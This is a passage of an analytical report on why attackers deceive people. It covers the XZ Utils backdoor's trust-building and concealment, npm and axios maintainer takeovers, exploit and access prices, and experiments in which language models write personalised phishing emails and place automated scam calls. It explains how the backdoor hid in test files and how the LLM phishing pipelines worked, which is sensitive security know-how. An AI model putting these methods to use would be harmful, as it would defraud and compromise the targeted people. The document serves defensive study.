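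It is unclear how much the pressure mattered. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and he plainly needed help. The complaints may only have hastened a handover that Tan's work had already made likely. Without that work, Collin would have had nobody to hand over to, and the complaints would have achieved little.

The complaints did not look unusual at the time. In *A microcosm of the interactions in open source projects*, Mensching (2024) treated the exchange as an example of how users wear maintainers out, and was unsure whether to call Kumar an accomplice.

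### Control of the releases

By the end of 2022, Tan could add changes to the project's main code himself. In January 2023, Collin built his last release before the attack. The timeline dates Tan's first release to that March, though Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Tan also arranged for a Google service that tests open-source programs to report flaws to him. In January 2024, he moved the project's web page to GitHub, a site for hosting code, where he could control it. Collin says that only he kept access to the project's original website and code repository.

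Tan planted the back door on 23 February 2024, inside files for testing the program. Testing a compression program requires damaged and unusual files, which reviewers cannot read as they would ordinary code. The files did nothing by themselves. The script that activated them was only in the release package that Tan built and signed the next day, not in the public code. Such packages normally contain some extra files, so the difference was not suspicious.

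The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux shipped a modified OpenSSH that loaded part of XZ. The back door replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check a visitor's cryptographic key. Anyone who held a particular secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

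After more than two years of patience, Tan began to hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would have cut the connection between OpenSSH and XZ, and the component's maintainers accepted it five days later. Around the same time, Red Hat's testing tools began reporting errors caused by the back door. Tan published a corrected version on 9 March with a false explanation of what he had fixed. He wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new release adopted. Accounts with no other trace on the internet urged Debian to take it, and Debian did so on 27 March.

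### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the XZ update and 0.807 seconds after it. He had also seen errors from a memory-checking tool. He first suspected Debian's copy of XZ, then found that the original was at fault. He alerted Debian and other Linux developers on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and published his findings the next day, stressing that he was not a security researcher.

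The timing limited the damage. Freund found that mostly pre-release versions of Linux had adopted the bad releases, and Red Hat describes the affected systems as very limited in number. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anybody used the back door. According to the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers still found several copies in August 2025 in old Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software, and Debian declined to remove them because it regarded them as historical artefacts.

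The potential reach was much greater. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using XZ Utils. That figure measures how widely Linux relies on the program, not how many servers Tan could have entered. The back door worked only on certain systems, and Tan would have needed to reach a server's login service over a network. Many careful organisations keep that service behind a firewall, which he would have had to get past first.

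Freund found the back door by luck, but other things also threatened the plan. Red Hat had seen errors from the same code, and the change that cut OpenSSH off from XZ would eventually have blocked this route of attack in new versions of Linux. But Tan had already explained the errors away, and a better-made back door might not have slowed logins at all.

### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly identified Tan, and the name may stand for several people. Freund considered whether somebody had taken over an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Participants on a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2024) noted that Tan had joined a chat network through a Singaporean VPN, which hides a user's real location. Some looked for clues in the time zones attached to Tan's changes, but a participant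 pointed out in another Openwall message that anyone can fake those.

The link between Tan and the complaining accounts is also an inference. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses had never appeared elsewhere, even in leaked data, which suggests that someone invented them for the purpose. According to the timeline, the accounts never returned to the list, but Ens did write once more, in March 2024, and Collin answered in detail. BTW Media notes that the timeline does not prove that one person or organisation controlled all the accounts. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links either.

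An operation this long with no income suggests a patient employer, such as an intelligence service. But most of Tan's work was light, and he seems to have used automated tools for some of it. One person could have done it part-time, perhaps while building trust in other projects under other names. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build.

### Why the usual checks did not apply

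The callers at Twitter and MGM pretended to be someone the organisation already trusted, and had to get what they wanted before anyone checked. Tan did not impersonate a trusted person. XZ Utils did not require contributors to prove who they were, so Collin had no colleague to call back and no employee record to check. A hardware key would not have stopped Tan, because he logged in to his own account. He communicated in writing, so he could take a day over each reply and no accent or hesitation could give him away.

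Collin also had good reasons to trust Tan. He could judge Tan only by his work, which was useful for two years. North Korea's fake IT workers also benefit from being judged only by their work. Stricter vetting would have put off honest volunteers too, and Collin had few. An expert quoted in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) stresses that a single person maintained this widely used component without the support it needed.

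*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a paper on securing software for robots, points out that Tan's releases carried a genuine signature, so no signature check could have rejected them. It suggests that two of three independent people should approve each release, which helps only if the second person finds the problem. In late February 2024, Tan disabled one of XZ's security features with a tiny typo, and Collin is recorded as the person who added that change to the code. The timeline suggests that he probably overlooked the typo. Building the package independently from the public code would have been a more reliable check, because that build would have left out Tan's script.

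Others have apparently tried similar approaches. *Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a warning from the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects. The foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names, whose senders asked to be made maintainers of a popular project although they had hardly contributed to it. *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* (Willison) describes an earlier case at F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps. A newcomer offered a much-requested improvement and unknown accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it, but it turned out to contain a security flaw.

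### Faster attacks on maintainers, 2025 and 2026

Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account, which is much quicker than becoming a maintainer. On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon received an email about resetting his two-factor authentication that appeared to come from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. He fell for it, and the attackers used his account to publish altered versions of 18 packages, with code that redirected cryptocurrency payments. In a post quoted in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, Junon said the email "looked very legitimate" and that he had had a stressful week.

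The attack began at around 13:00 UTC, and CyberInsider reports that the security company Aikido detected it at 13:16. Together, the packages were downloaded more than 2 billion times a week, or about 12 million times an hour. The hourly figure overstates the number of victims, because one computer can download a package many times and many projects stay on older versions. According to Koi, developers contained the attack within hours.

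In March 2026, attackers spent about two weeks targeting Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the npm package axios. According to his account, quoted at length in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what were probably fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined a video meeting, apparently with several people. After that, he got a message that something on his computer was out of date, and the program he installed gave the attackers control of the computer. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

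The attackers here patiently set up a situation in which they could use the old tactic of rushing their target. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, admits that he always clicks "yes" when a meeting program prompts him to install something at the last minute, because he doesn't want to be late.

Before the attack, npm had made phishing-resistant second factors mandatory and limited new publishing tokens to seven days. VentureBeat reports that the attackers used an older, long-lived token. They published the first bad version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users reported it about 40 minutes later, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. A second maintainer raised the alarm again, but Datadog says he could not revoke the stolen account's access. npm removed the bad versions at 03:15.

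| | XZ Utils | Junon's npm packages | axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation with the victim | Nearly 28 months | One email | About two weeks |
| What the attackers gained | Release rights of their own | A maintainer's login | A maintainer's computer and login |
| First bad release to discovery | 33 days | About 16 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Potential reach | Nearly 30,000 Linux packages | Over 2 billion downloads a week | Up to 300 million downloads a week, according to Techzine |

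Tan probably gained much of the extra time through his patience. When attackers steal an account, the owner or a colleague can disown the new release, but Tan was entitled to publish his. He also built a back door that waited for a command, whereas the code in Junon's packages started interfering with payments immediately.

Attacks on open-source software have continued. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked a North Korean group to a surge in such attacks. In November 2026, attackers used maintainers' accounts to publish malicious versions of two more programs, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026). The compromise of these accounts does not by itself show that anyone deceived their owners.

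### One maintainer and many hardened systems

A bank can train its staff, issue hardware keys and install every update promptly, and still run software from a volunteer it has never heard of. Prompt updating would even have brought in Tan's back door sooner. Deceiving a maintainer is therefore one of the few ways an attacker can use persuasion to get into many well-defended systems without contacting anyone at the organizations that run them. If Tan had succeeded, his victims would probably have appeared in breach statistics under software flaws or compromised suppliers, because none of their employees would have been involved.

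The same reach makes such a plan harder to keep secret, because every additional system that runs the altered software gives someone else a chance to notice something odd, and the attacker cannot know in advance who will look. After two years of satisfying one tired maintainer, Tan needed his program to behave normally on the computers of thousands of engineers. An attacker could reduce this risk by altering only the copies sent to chosen victims, but open-source projects usually publish the same package to everyone.

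## Why attackers choose people: cost, risk and reward

The attackers in these cases ranged from teenagers with telephones to someone who worked on XZ Utils for more than two years. The most common explanation for such choices is that attackers take whichever route they expect to gain most from. Known prices broadly support this, although deception saves much less money when the alternative is a known, unpatched flaw than when it is a zero-day.

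### The expected-gain model

An attacker's expected gain from one attempt is:

(chance of success × value of success) − cost − (chance of arrest × loss from arrest)

The cost includes the attacker's time. The value is what he can get out of the access, which may be much less than the victim loses. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use a similar formula for attacks on large numbers of internet users. They add up the likely gains from everyone attacked, allowing for the chance that a bank stops the fraud, and subtract the cost of reaching them, but they don't include the risk of arrest.

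Suppose a thief could sell a company's customer records for $100,000. He can telephone the company's help desk or buy an exploit for its firewall, and he reckons that an arrest would cost him $300,000. All the figures are invented:

| | Phone call | Exploit | Cheaper exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected proceeds | $20,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
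| Chance of arrest | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss from arrest | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected gain | $12,000 | −$23,000 | $17,000 |

When the exploit costs $100,000, the thief does better by calling, since the exploit would lose him money on average. If its price falls below $65,000 and nothing else changes, he does better by buying the exploit.

Even at $100,000, the exploit becomes the better choice once the records are worth more than about $158,000, because its higher chance of success then outweighs its price. The thief can also reuse an exploit, whereas he has to prepare a new call for each company. If he attacks ten similar companies before they install a patch, the exploit costs him $10,000 per company.

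Florêncio and Herley conclude that the best route for an attacker with a single target is the one with the highest ratio of success to cost. Their formula does not always support this. In the example, the call gives ten percentage points of success probability per $1,000 and the cheaper exploit gives only 1.3, but the exploit has the higher expected gain. The ratio is a better guide for an attacker who has little money or can keep trying.

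### What exploits and logins cost

Published exploit prices vary in reliability. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, separates documented sales from brokers' public offers and from asking prices on criminal forums. It estimates that brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of the maximum they advertise. Advertised prices can also be too low. The head of the Russian broker Operation Zero, quoted by SecurityWeek, said two competitors were probably offering more than their outdated public lists showed.

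The table also includes brokers' offers reported by the news site ForkLog and the security writer Paganini, and a forum advert from Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). The prices of company access come from Verizon, and the price of the phishing service comes from RAND.

| What the attacker buys | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an iPhone without a click | Up to $7 million | Broker's offer, 2026 |
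| Way into one locked iPhone, for the FBI | $900,000 | Reported sale, 2016 |
| Exploit for a FortiGate firewall | Up to $200,000 | Broker's offer, 2023 |
| Exploit for Microsoft Word | Up to $150,000 | Broker's offer, 2023 |
| Exploit for Joomla, a website program | $80,000 | Asking price, 2026 |
| Exploit for Flash | $39,000 to $45,000 | Leaked sales, 2013–2015 |
| Administrator's access to a company | About $1,300 | Typical price |
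| Ordinary user's access to a company | About $700 | Typical price |
| Phishing service that gets past login codes | $400 a month | Rental price |

One of the best-documented recent sales shows why public offers should be read with caution. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, sold eight stolen exploit components to Operation Zero. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* puts the contracts at $4 million, but he received only $1.3 million, or about $162,500 per component. Operation Zero had publicly offered up to $20 million, but for a complete chain of flaws that would take over a phone, so the two prices are hardly comparable. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams had to forfeit the $1.3 million as well as go to prison.

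An administrator's login at an ordinary company therefore costs less than 1% of the top offer for a firewall exploit. The gap is smaller in practice, because most attackers don't need a zero-day. Trend Micro studied criminal forums from January 2023 to January 2026 and found lasting demand for exploits of flaws that already had patches. These exploits are cheap and bring in steady income, because so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched. A criminal deciding whether to make a phone call is more likely to compare it with one of these exploits than with a $200,000 one.

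Access to valuable targets is also becoming more expensive. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports higher asking prices on five forums in the second half of 2025, and more interest in large organisations, particularly in government, retail and IT. Rapid7 sells security services, and asking prices don't show what buyers paid, but the finding fits the model in which buyers will pay more for access that they can turn into more money.

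### Bribes and the Coinbase case

Bribes have no published prices. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' personal data, so that they could pose as Coinbase and trick the customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The criminals also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft secret. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

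Customers suing over the breach allege that an employee of one contractor received $200 for each photograph of an account record. If so, each record cost far less than any exploit in the table. The agents could already see the data as part of their jobs, so the criminals did not have to defeat any technical protection.

Bribery is riskier than deception because the employee knows he is dealing with a criminal and can report the offer or testify later. This may be why bribery seems fairly rare. Mandiant found that criminals had bribed employees or contractors for their logins in 2025, but insiders of all kinds made up only 6% of its cases. North Korean IT workers accounted for at least 3% of cases, so bribery accounted for at most about 3%. States may make a similar calculation, since ForkLog reports that they find exploits cheaper and safer than recruiting agents.

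### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm even though many neglect basic precautions. He distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets from attacks that require work on each one. Bulk phishing is the first kind, since sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*).

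Most of the deceptions in the cases above are of the second kind. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives Mitnick's labour-intensive methods and well-researched spear phishing as examples of attacks that do not scale. An attacker who works on each target individually reaches far fewer people, so he has to pick targets of above-average value. According to Herley, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so such an attacker ignores almost everybody.

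He also has to recognise the right targets in advance. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. If a fraction *d* of targets is viable, each viable one yields a net gain *G*, and each failure costs *C*, then attacking everyone is profitable only if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a call costs $2,000 and one company in a hundred is viable. To profit on average, a caller who picked companies at random would need a net gain of more than $198,000 from each success. He would also need enough money to survive a run of failures. In an example from the same paper, an attacker has $10,000, enough for 500 attempts at $20 each. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, he has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of spending everything without finding a victim.

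Herley uses this reasoning to explain why scam emails that promise a share of a fortune so often mention Nigeria, even though many people associate the country with this fraud. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named some other West African country. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer then has to correspond with everyone who replies. An absurd story puts off sceptical readers, who would take up the scammer's time and never pay. The explanation is plausible, but Herley has no evidence from scammers, who may have copied emails that had worked before.

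Callers who target companies make their stories as believable as they can. They have already chosen the company, often a large one whose revenue is public, and an employee who sees through the story may warn colleagues.

Attackers also have to turn access into money. Most bank transfers are reversible, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs somebody to receive the money and send it on in a form that the bank cannot take back. Herley argues that thieves find it harder to recruit these helpers than to steal passwords. The Twitter hackers had a similar problem, and earned only about $118,000 in bitcoin from the famous accounts they took over.

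Ransomware largely solves this problem, because the victim pays the attacker directly. Caesars reportedly paid about $15 million, far more than an attacker would spend on phone calls. This probably helps explain why criminals now work so hard to deceive employees of individual companies, even though such attacks do not scale.

### Whether an attacker looks for the weakest link

Florêncio and Herley's model also limits the "weakest link" claim. They note that about 20% of users choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer become victims. An attacker who learns one person's dog's name may get into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth. Careless users are safe when there are too few of them to make the whole attack profitable.

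A company that an attacker has singled out has no such protection. Florêncio and Herley accept that an attacker with one target will look for its weakest point, but they exclude such attackers, including states, from their analysis. They also study consumers rather than companies. Their results therefore explain why few people receive a carefully researched phone call, but not what happens when a capable attacker badly wants to enter a hardened organisation.

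### The work-averse attacker

The best quantitative evidence that attackers avoid unnecessary costs comes from Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They assume that developing an exploit is expensive and that reusing it costs almost nothing. An attacker should then keep an old exploit until patches have made it unprofitable. In their model, he puts off developing a new one as long as:

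*C* / (*rN*) > *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*) × (additional share of machines reached)

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue per machine, *N* the number of machines, *λ* how fast owners patch them, and *δ* the attacker's preference for money now over money later. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no additional machines, so the right-hand side is zero and the attacker has no reason to develop it.

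They tested the model on about 2.3 million records of successive attacks, collected in 2013 from computers with Symantec's security software. As predicted, attackers mostly used the same flaw again, and the next attack was more likely to use a new flaw only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same one. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit took almost no work to develop because it was little more than a copy of the first. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), similarly found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

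The model's main regression accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The model covers mass attackers choosing between software flaws and does not compare exploits with deception. It does support the general idea that attackers do not adopt a new method while an old one works. By the same logic, a group that succeeds with a false story over the phone should keep using it until companies change their checks, which is roughly what Scattered Spider did with help desks.

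### Lack of technical skill

One rival explanation is that many attackers deceive people because they lack the skill for more technical attacks. If so, skilled groups should rarely use deception, and it should become less common as ready-made exploits spread.

The first prediction fits Verizon's recent espionage figures but not the older ones. The GRU phished John Podesta even though it had zero-days, and North Korean hackers combine long deceptions with considerable technical skill. The attackers at MGM probably got in by deceiving a help desk, but they needed considerable technical skill for what they did afterwards.

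Attackers can also buy exploits they cannot develop themselves. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in which the Russian security company BI.ZONE examined adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Some sales took less than six hours. In 34% of the adverts, the seller claimed that the buyer would not need a login, and 44% concerned systems reachable from the internet. Nobody has independently confirmed the sellers' claims.

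Allodi and colleagues think exploits are unlikely to be scarce merely because few people can write them, since many sellers compete in criminal markets. Allodi (2018) had infiltrated one such market in Russia to study its trade in attack tools.

Lack of skill still matters, but the model can treat it as a cost. A beginner has to buy an exploit that an expert could write, so a phone call is more attractive to him. Some of the adverts show that an attack can combine the two routes. One seller offered a tool that would supposedly take over a Google account after one click on a link, but the buyer would still have to persuade somebody to click.

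### Difficulty of prosecution

The difficulty of prosecuting social engineering may explain why people commit computer crime instead of robbing banks, but it would explain why they choose deception over exploits only if deception carried less risk of arrest. Herley assumes that this risk is negligible for internet attackers in general, so it would give them no reason to prefer either method.

If anything, callers seem to run the greater risk. They leave recordings and phone records, and many of those who called American and British companies lived in countries whose police could arrest them. If the risk of arrest determined which method attackers chose, arrests should have reduced the calls. British police arrested four people over the attacks on retailers in July 2025, but voice phishing was more common in Mandiant's cases that year than in earlier years. Teenagers may underestimate the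 risk, and their choice depends on the risk they perceive.

### Spending on software first

A third rival explanation is that companies protect their software first and leave their employees exposed. If so, deception should be most common where the software is best maintained. This fits well with Mandiant's cloud investigations, in which attackers got in through deception much more often than through exploits, and with the shift from email phishing to phone calls.

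This explanation fits the expected-gain model, because better protection of one route lowers its chance of success or raises its cost. Conversely, when organisations patch more slowly, exploits should become more common, as they did in Verizon's 2026 edition.

Few of the additional break-ins seem to have required newly discovered flaws. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Attackers apparently reached more victims with each flaw or relied more on old flaws, and either lowers the cost per victim. Lack of skill could explain the rise only if exploits had become much easier to get or use, which is possible given the revived trade in old exploits. Fear of arrest is a poor explanation because calls also increased.

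### Tests with independent prices

The expected-gain model can explain almost any change in attackers' behaviour after the fact, because one can always assume that a cost or a chance of success shifted. The model is more convincing when someone has measured the cost separately.

Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* provides one such test. In old price lists from a Chinese exploit-buying programme called Nvwa, flaws in edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways were much cheaper than exploits for users' computers and phones. States later turned to attacking these devices, as the model would predict. But the prices may have been low because the flaws were easy to find, which would also have attracted attackers.

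Apple says the only system-level attacks on iPhones it sees in use come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop and targets very few people. Apple has an interest in saying so, but the prices brokers offer for iPhone exploits also suggest that such attacks are expensive. An ordinary thief who wants to get into somebody's iPhone therefore has little choice but to trick the owner or find out the passcode.

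Both costs are falling quickly. Researchers have produced personalised phishing emails for about three cents each. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that finding one critical browser flaw with a publicly available AI model cost $43 in July 2026 and $4 in September. An attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

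## Automated phishing experiments: whether success holds at machine scale

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to send every employee of a company a different phishing email had to research and write each one. Language models can now do this for about three cents an email. When researchers tried it on the staff of a German university, 10% of the recipients clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% for generic messages. At the 10% rate, an attacker who needs a single click has a 95% chance of getting it by emailing 29 people. His chances are much worse if one report can stop the campaign, if he has to deceive two particular people, or if a click does not give him access to anything.

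### Three-cent emails at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig. The experiment imitated an attacker who starts with only email addresses. A program searched the web for each address and passed the first five results to small language models. The models picked out the information about that person, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and composed an email. Most of the emails were about academic matters, such as conference invitations.

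The search found public information on 4,010 employees. The researchers sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand to another 100, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The rest received one of two generic messages, either a fake password notice based on the university's own training emails or an AI-written invitation to a survey.

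| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.

The paper concludes that AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.7, but the groups it compares differ. Most recipients of the generic messages were employees about whom the search had found nothing, and they seem to click less in general. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 employees with publicly available information, and on average about 6% of them clicked. Among such employees, AI personalisation nearly doubled the click rate.

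The human's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. With only 99 emails, the human's true click rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's result. The human's emails took about 29 minutes of expert work per click, while the AI's took about 45 seconds of computing per email and cost about 30 cents per click. At these prices, well-researched spear phishing does scale, though Herley gives it as an example of an attack that does not, and the AI's emails are less convincing.

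More information about the targets did not make the AI's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among people with short profiles, 12.1% among those with medium ones, and only 6.3% among those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and departed from their content, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

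A survey supports the idea that the right details matter more than the number of details. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that an AI had written about their own jobs. With each additional level of personal detail, the odds that they would say they'd click rose by 28%. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The participants knew that all the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how often they would click at work.

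The Braunschweig click rates could be lower or higher than those in a real attack. The university had told employees a week earlier to expect a phishing exercise, and the language models were small enough to run on one graphics card. A better model and an unsuspecting workforce would probably have produced more clicks. However, the university had also set its spam filter to let every email through, which could have raised the click rates. The paper treats the human result as an upper bound for better models, but the human spent only seven minutes per person, and both humans and machines can do better than that.

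### Why another experiment found 54%

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher click rates. The study had 101 participants. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a human checked and corrected the AI's work, and 12% for ordinary spam.

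Much of the gap comes from who took part and what they expected. Heiding and colleagues' participants were mostly students and other university affiliates who had signed up in return for a $5 gift card. They had stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message about research in their field was roughly what they expected. The staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, expected phishing and had been told to delete it. Knowing each participant's field also helped the AI find the right person online, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The study used leading commercial models of 2024, which may also account for some of the difference.

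Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% is compatible with a true rate of anything from 35% to 72%.

The tie between AI and human experts also means less than it seems to, because the experts wrote only one email, an invitation to join a research project, which went to everyone in their group. The AI's research on each recipient therefore did no better than one well-chosen message to people who were all likely to want such an offer. In Braunschweig, the human author wrote to each person separately and clearly beat the AI. The two results are consistent because they compare the AI with different kinds of human work.

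### The sender matters more than the writer

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues tested phishing emails written by GPT-4 against emails written by a communications professional on 9,129 employees of a large university in Texas. Both wrote for the same three situations, and the researchers adjusted the human's drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject and urgency, so that only the wording differed. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over an account.

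| Situation | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks for details about training | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| University offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Unknown colleague offers a job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% |

The AI did better with the eclipse email, but its overall lead is small enough to be due to chance. The scenario mattered far more. People were over four times as likely to click when the request seemed to come from their supervisor as when a stranger offered them a job. An attacker who can already write fluently gains little from better writing and much more from knowing who supervises whom, which many organisations publish, and from controlling an internal account, which he first has to get.

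### Automated telephone calls

Telephone calls used to be even harder to automate than personalised emails, because the caller has to respond immediately. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system the researchers built from commercial services that anyone can rent. One service turns the victim's speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and another service speaks it.

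The researchers paid 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company. ViKing called each participant three times and, in one call, tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all fictitious. Before the calls, the researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group more explicit instructions than the last.

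| Instructions to the "secretary" | Gave the information away |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of such information | 38% |
| The company has already been attacked by telephone | 33% |

Overall, 52% gave the information away, at a cost to the caller of between $0.50 and $1.16 per success.

These rates are probably too high for real companies. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, and being helpful was part of the role. They had also agreed to take the calls, while a real caller often reaches voicemail. A specific warning just before the call cut the success rate from 77% to 33%. This drop is more informative than the rates themselves, because the groups differed mainly in what they had been told.

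Of the 116 who did not give the information away, 48 offered to transfer the call or asked for an email instead of refusing, and the system hung up. A more persistent caller might have succeeded with some of them later. But if a company requires its staff to call back on a number from its own directory, these responses are as safe as refusing.

Listening for an artificial voice is unlikely to help people detect scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and correctly told human from synthetic voices only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The sample is tiny, but the participants had an advantage over people answering real calls, because they knew that some of the voices were artificial.

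### Ten lures and eight months in San Diego

The click rate also depends heavily on the email's story. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a 2023 trial in which UC San Diego Health sent more than 19,500 employees a simulated phishing email in each of eight months, using ten different lures. 1.8% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

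In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital's employees clicked a phishing link. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once and 26% at least twice. The repeat clickers made about two thirds of all the clicks, but they were a quarter of the workforce, so the hospital could not have solved its problem by retraining a few gullible people.

Retraining would not have achieved much anyway. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual course also made no measurable difference.

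Other large trials had similar results. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared lectures, lectures with exercises and no training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, and found no significant effect on clicks or reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who saw a voluntary training page after falling for an email became more likely to fall for later ones. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have thought the company was catching the dangerous emails for them.

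### How many people an attacker needs

Suppose each recipient clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each then avoids clicking with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* recipients avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person clicks is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Click rate | Source of the rate | Recipients needed for a 95% chance of one click |
|---|---|---|
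| 1.4% | Verizon's median for simulated phishing campaigns | 213 |
| 3.9% | Generic emails, Braunschweig | 76 |
| 10.0% | AI-personalised emails, Braunschweig | 29 |
| 24.2% | Human-personalised emails, Braunschweig | 11 |
| 30.8% | Holiday policy email, San Diego | 9 |

Personalisation matters little to an attacker who can email all thousand employees of a company and needs only one click, but it matters when there are few useful targets. If only twenty people can use a sensitive tool and the attacker emails all of them, the chance of at least one click is 55% with a generic message and 88% with an AI-personalised one.

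The formula also shows why training helps so little. If training lowers the click rate from 12% to 10.3%, the attacker has to email 28 people instead of 24.

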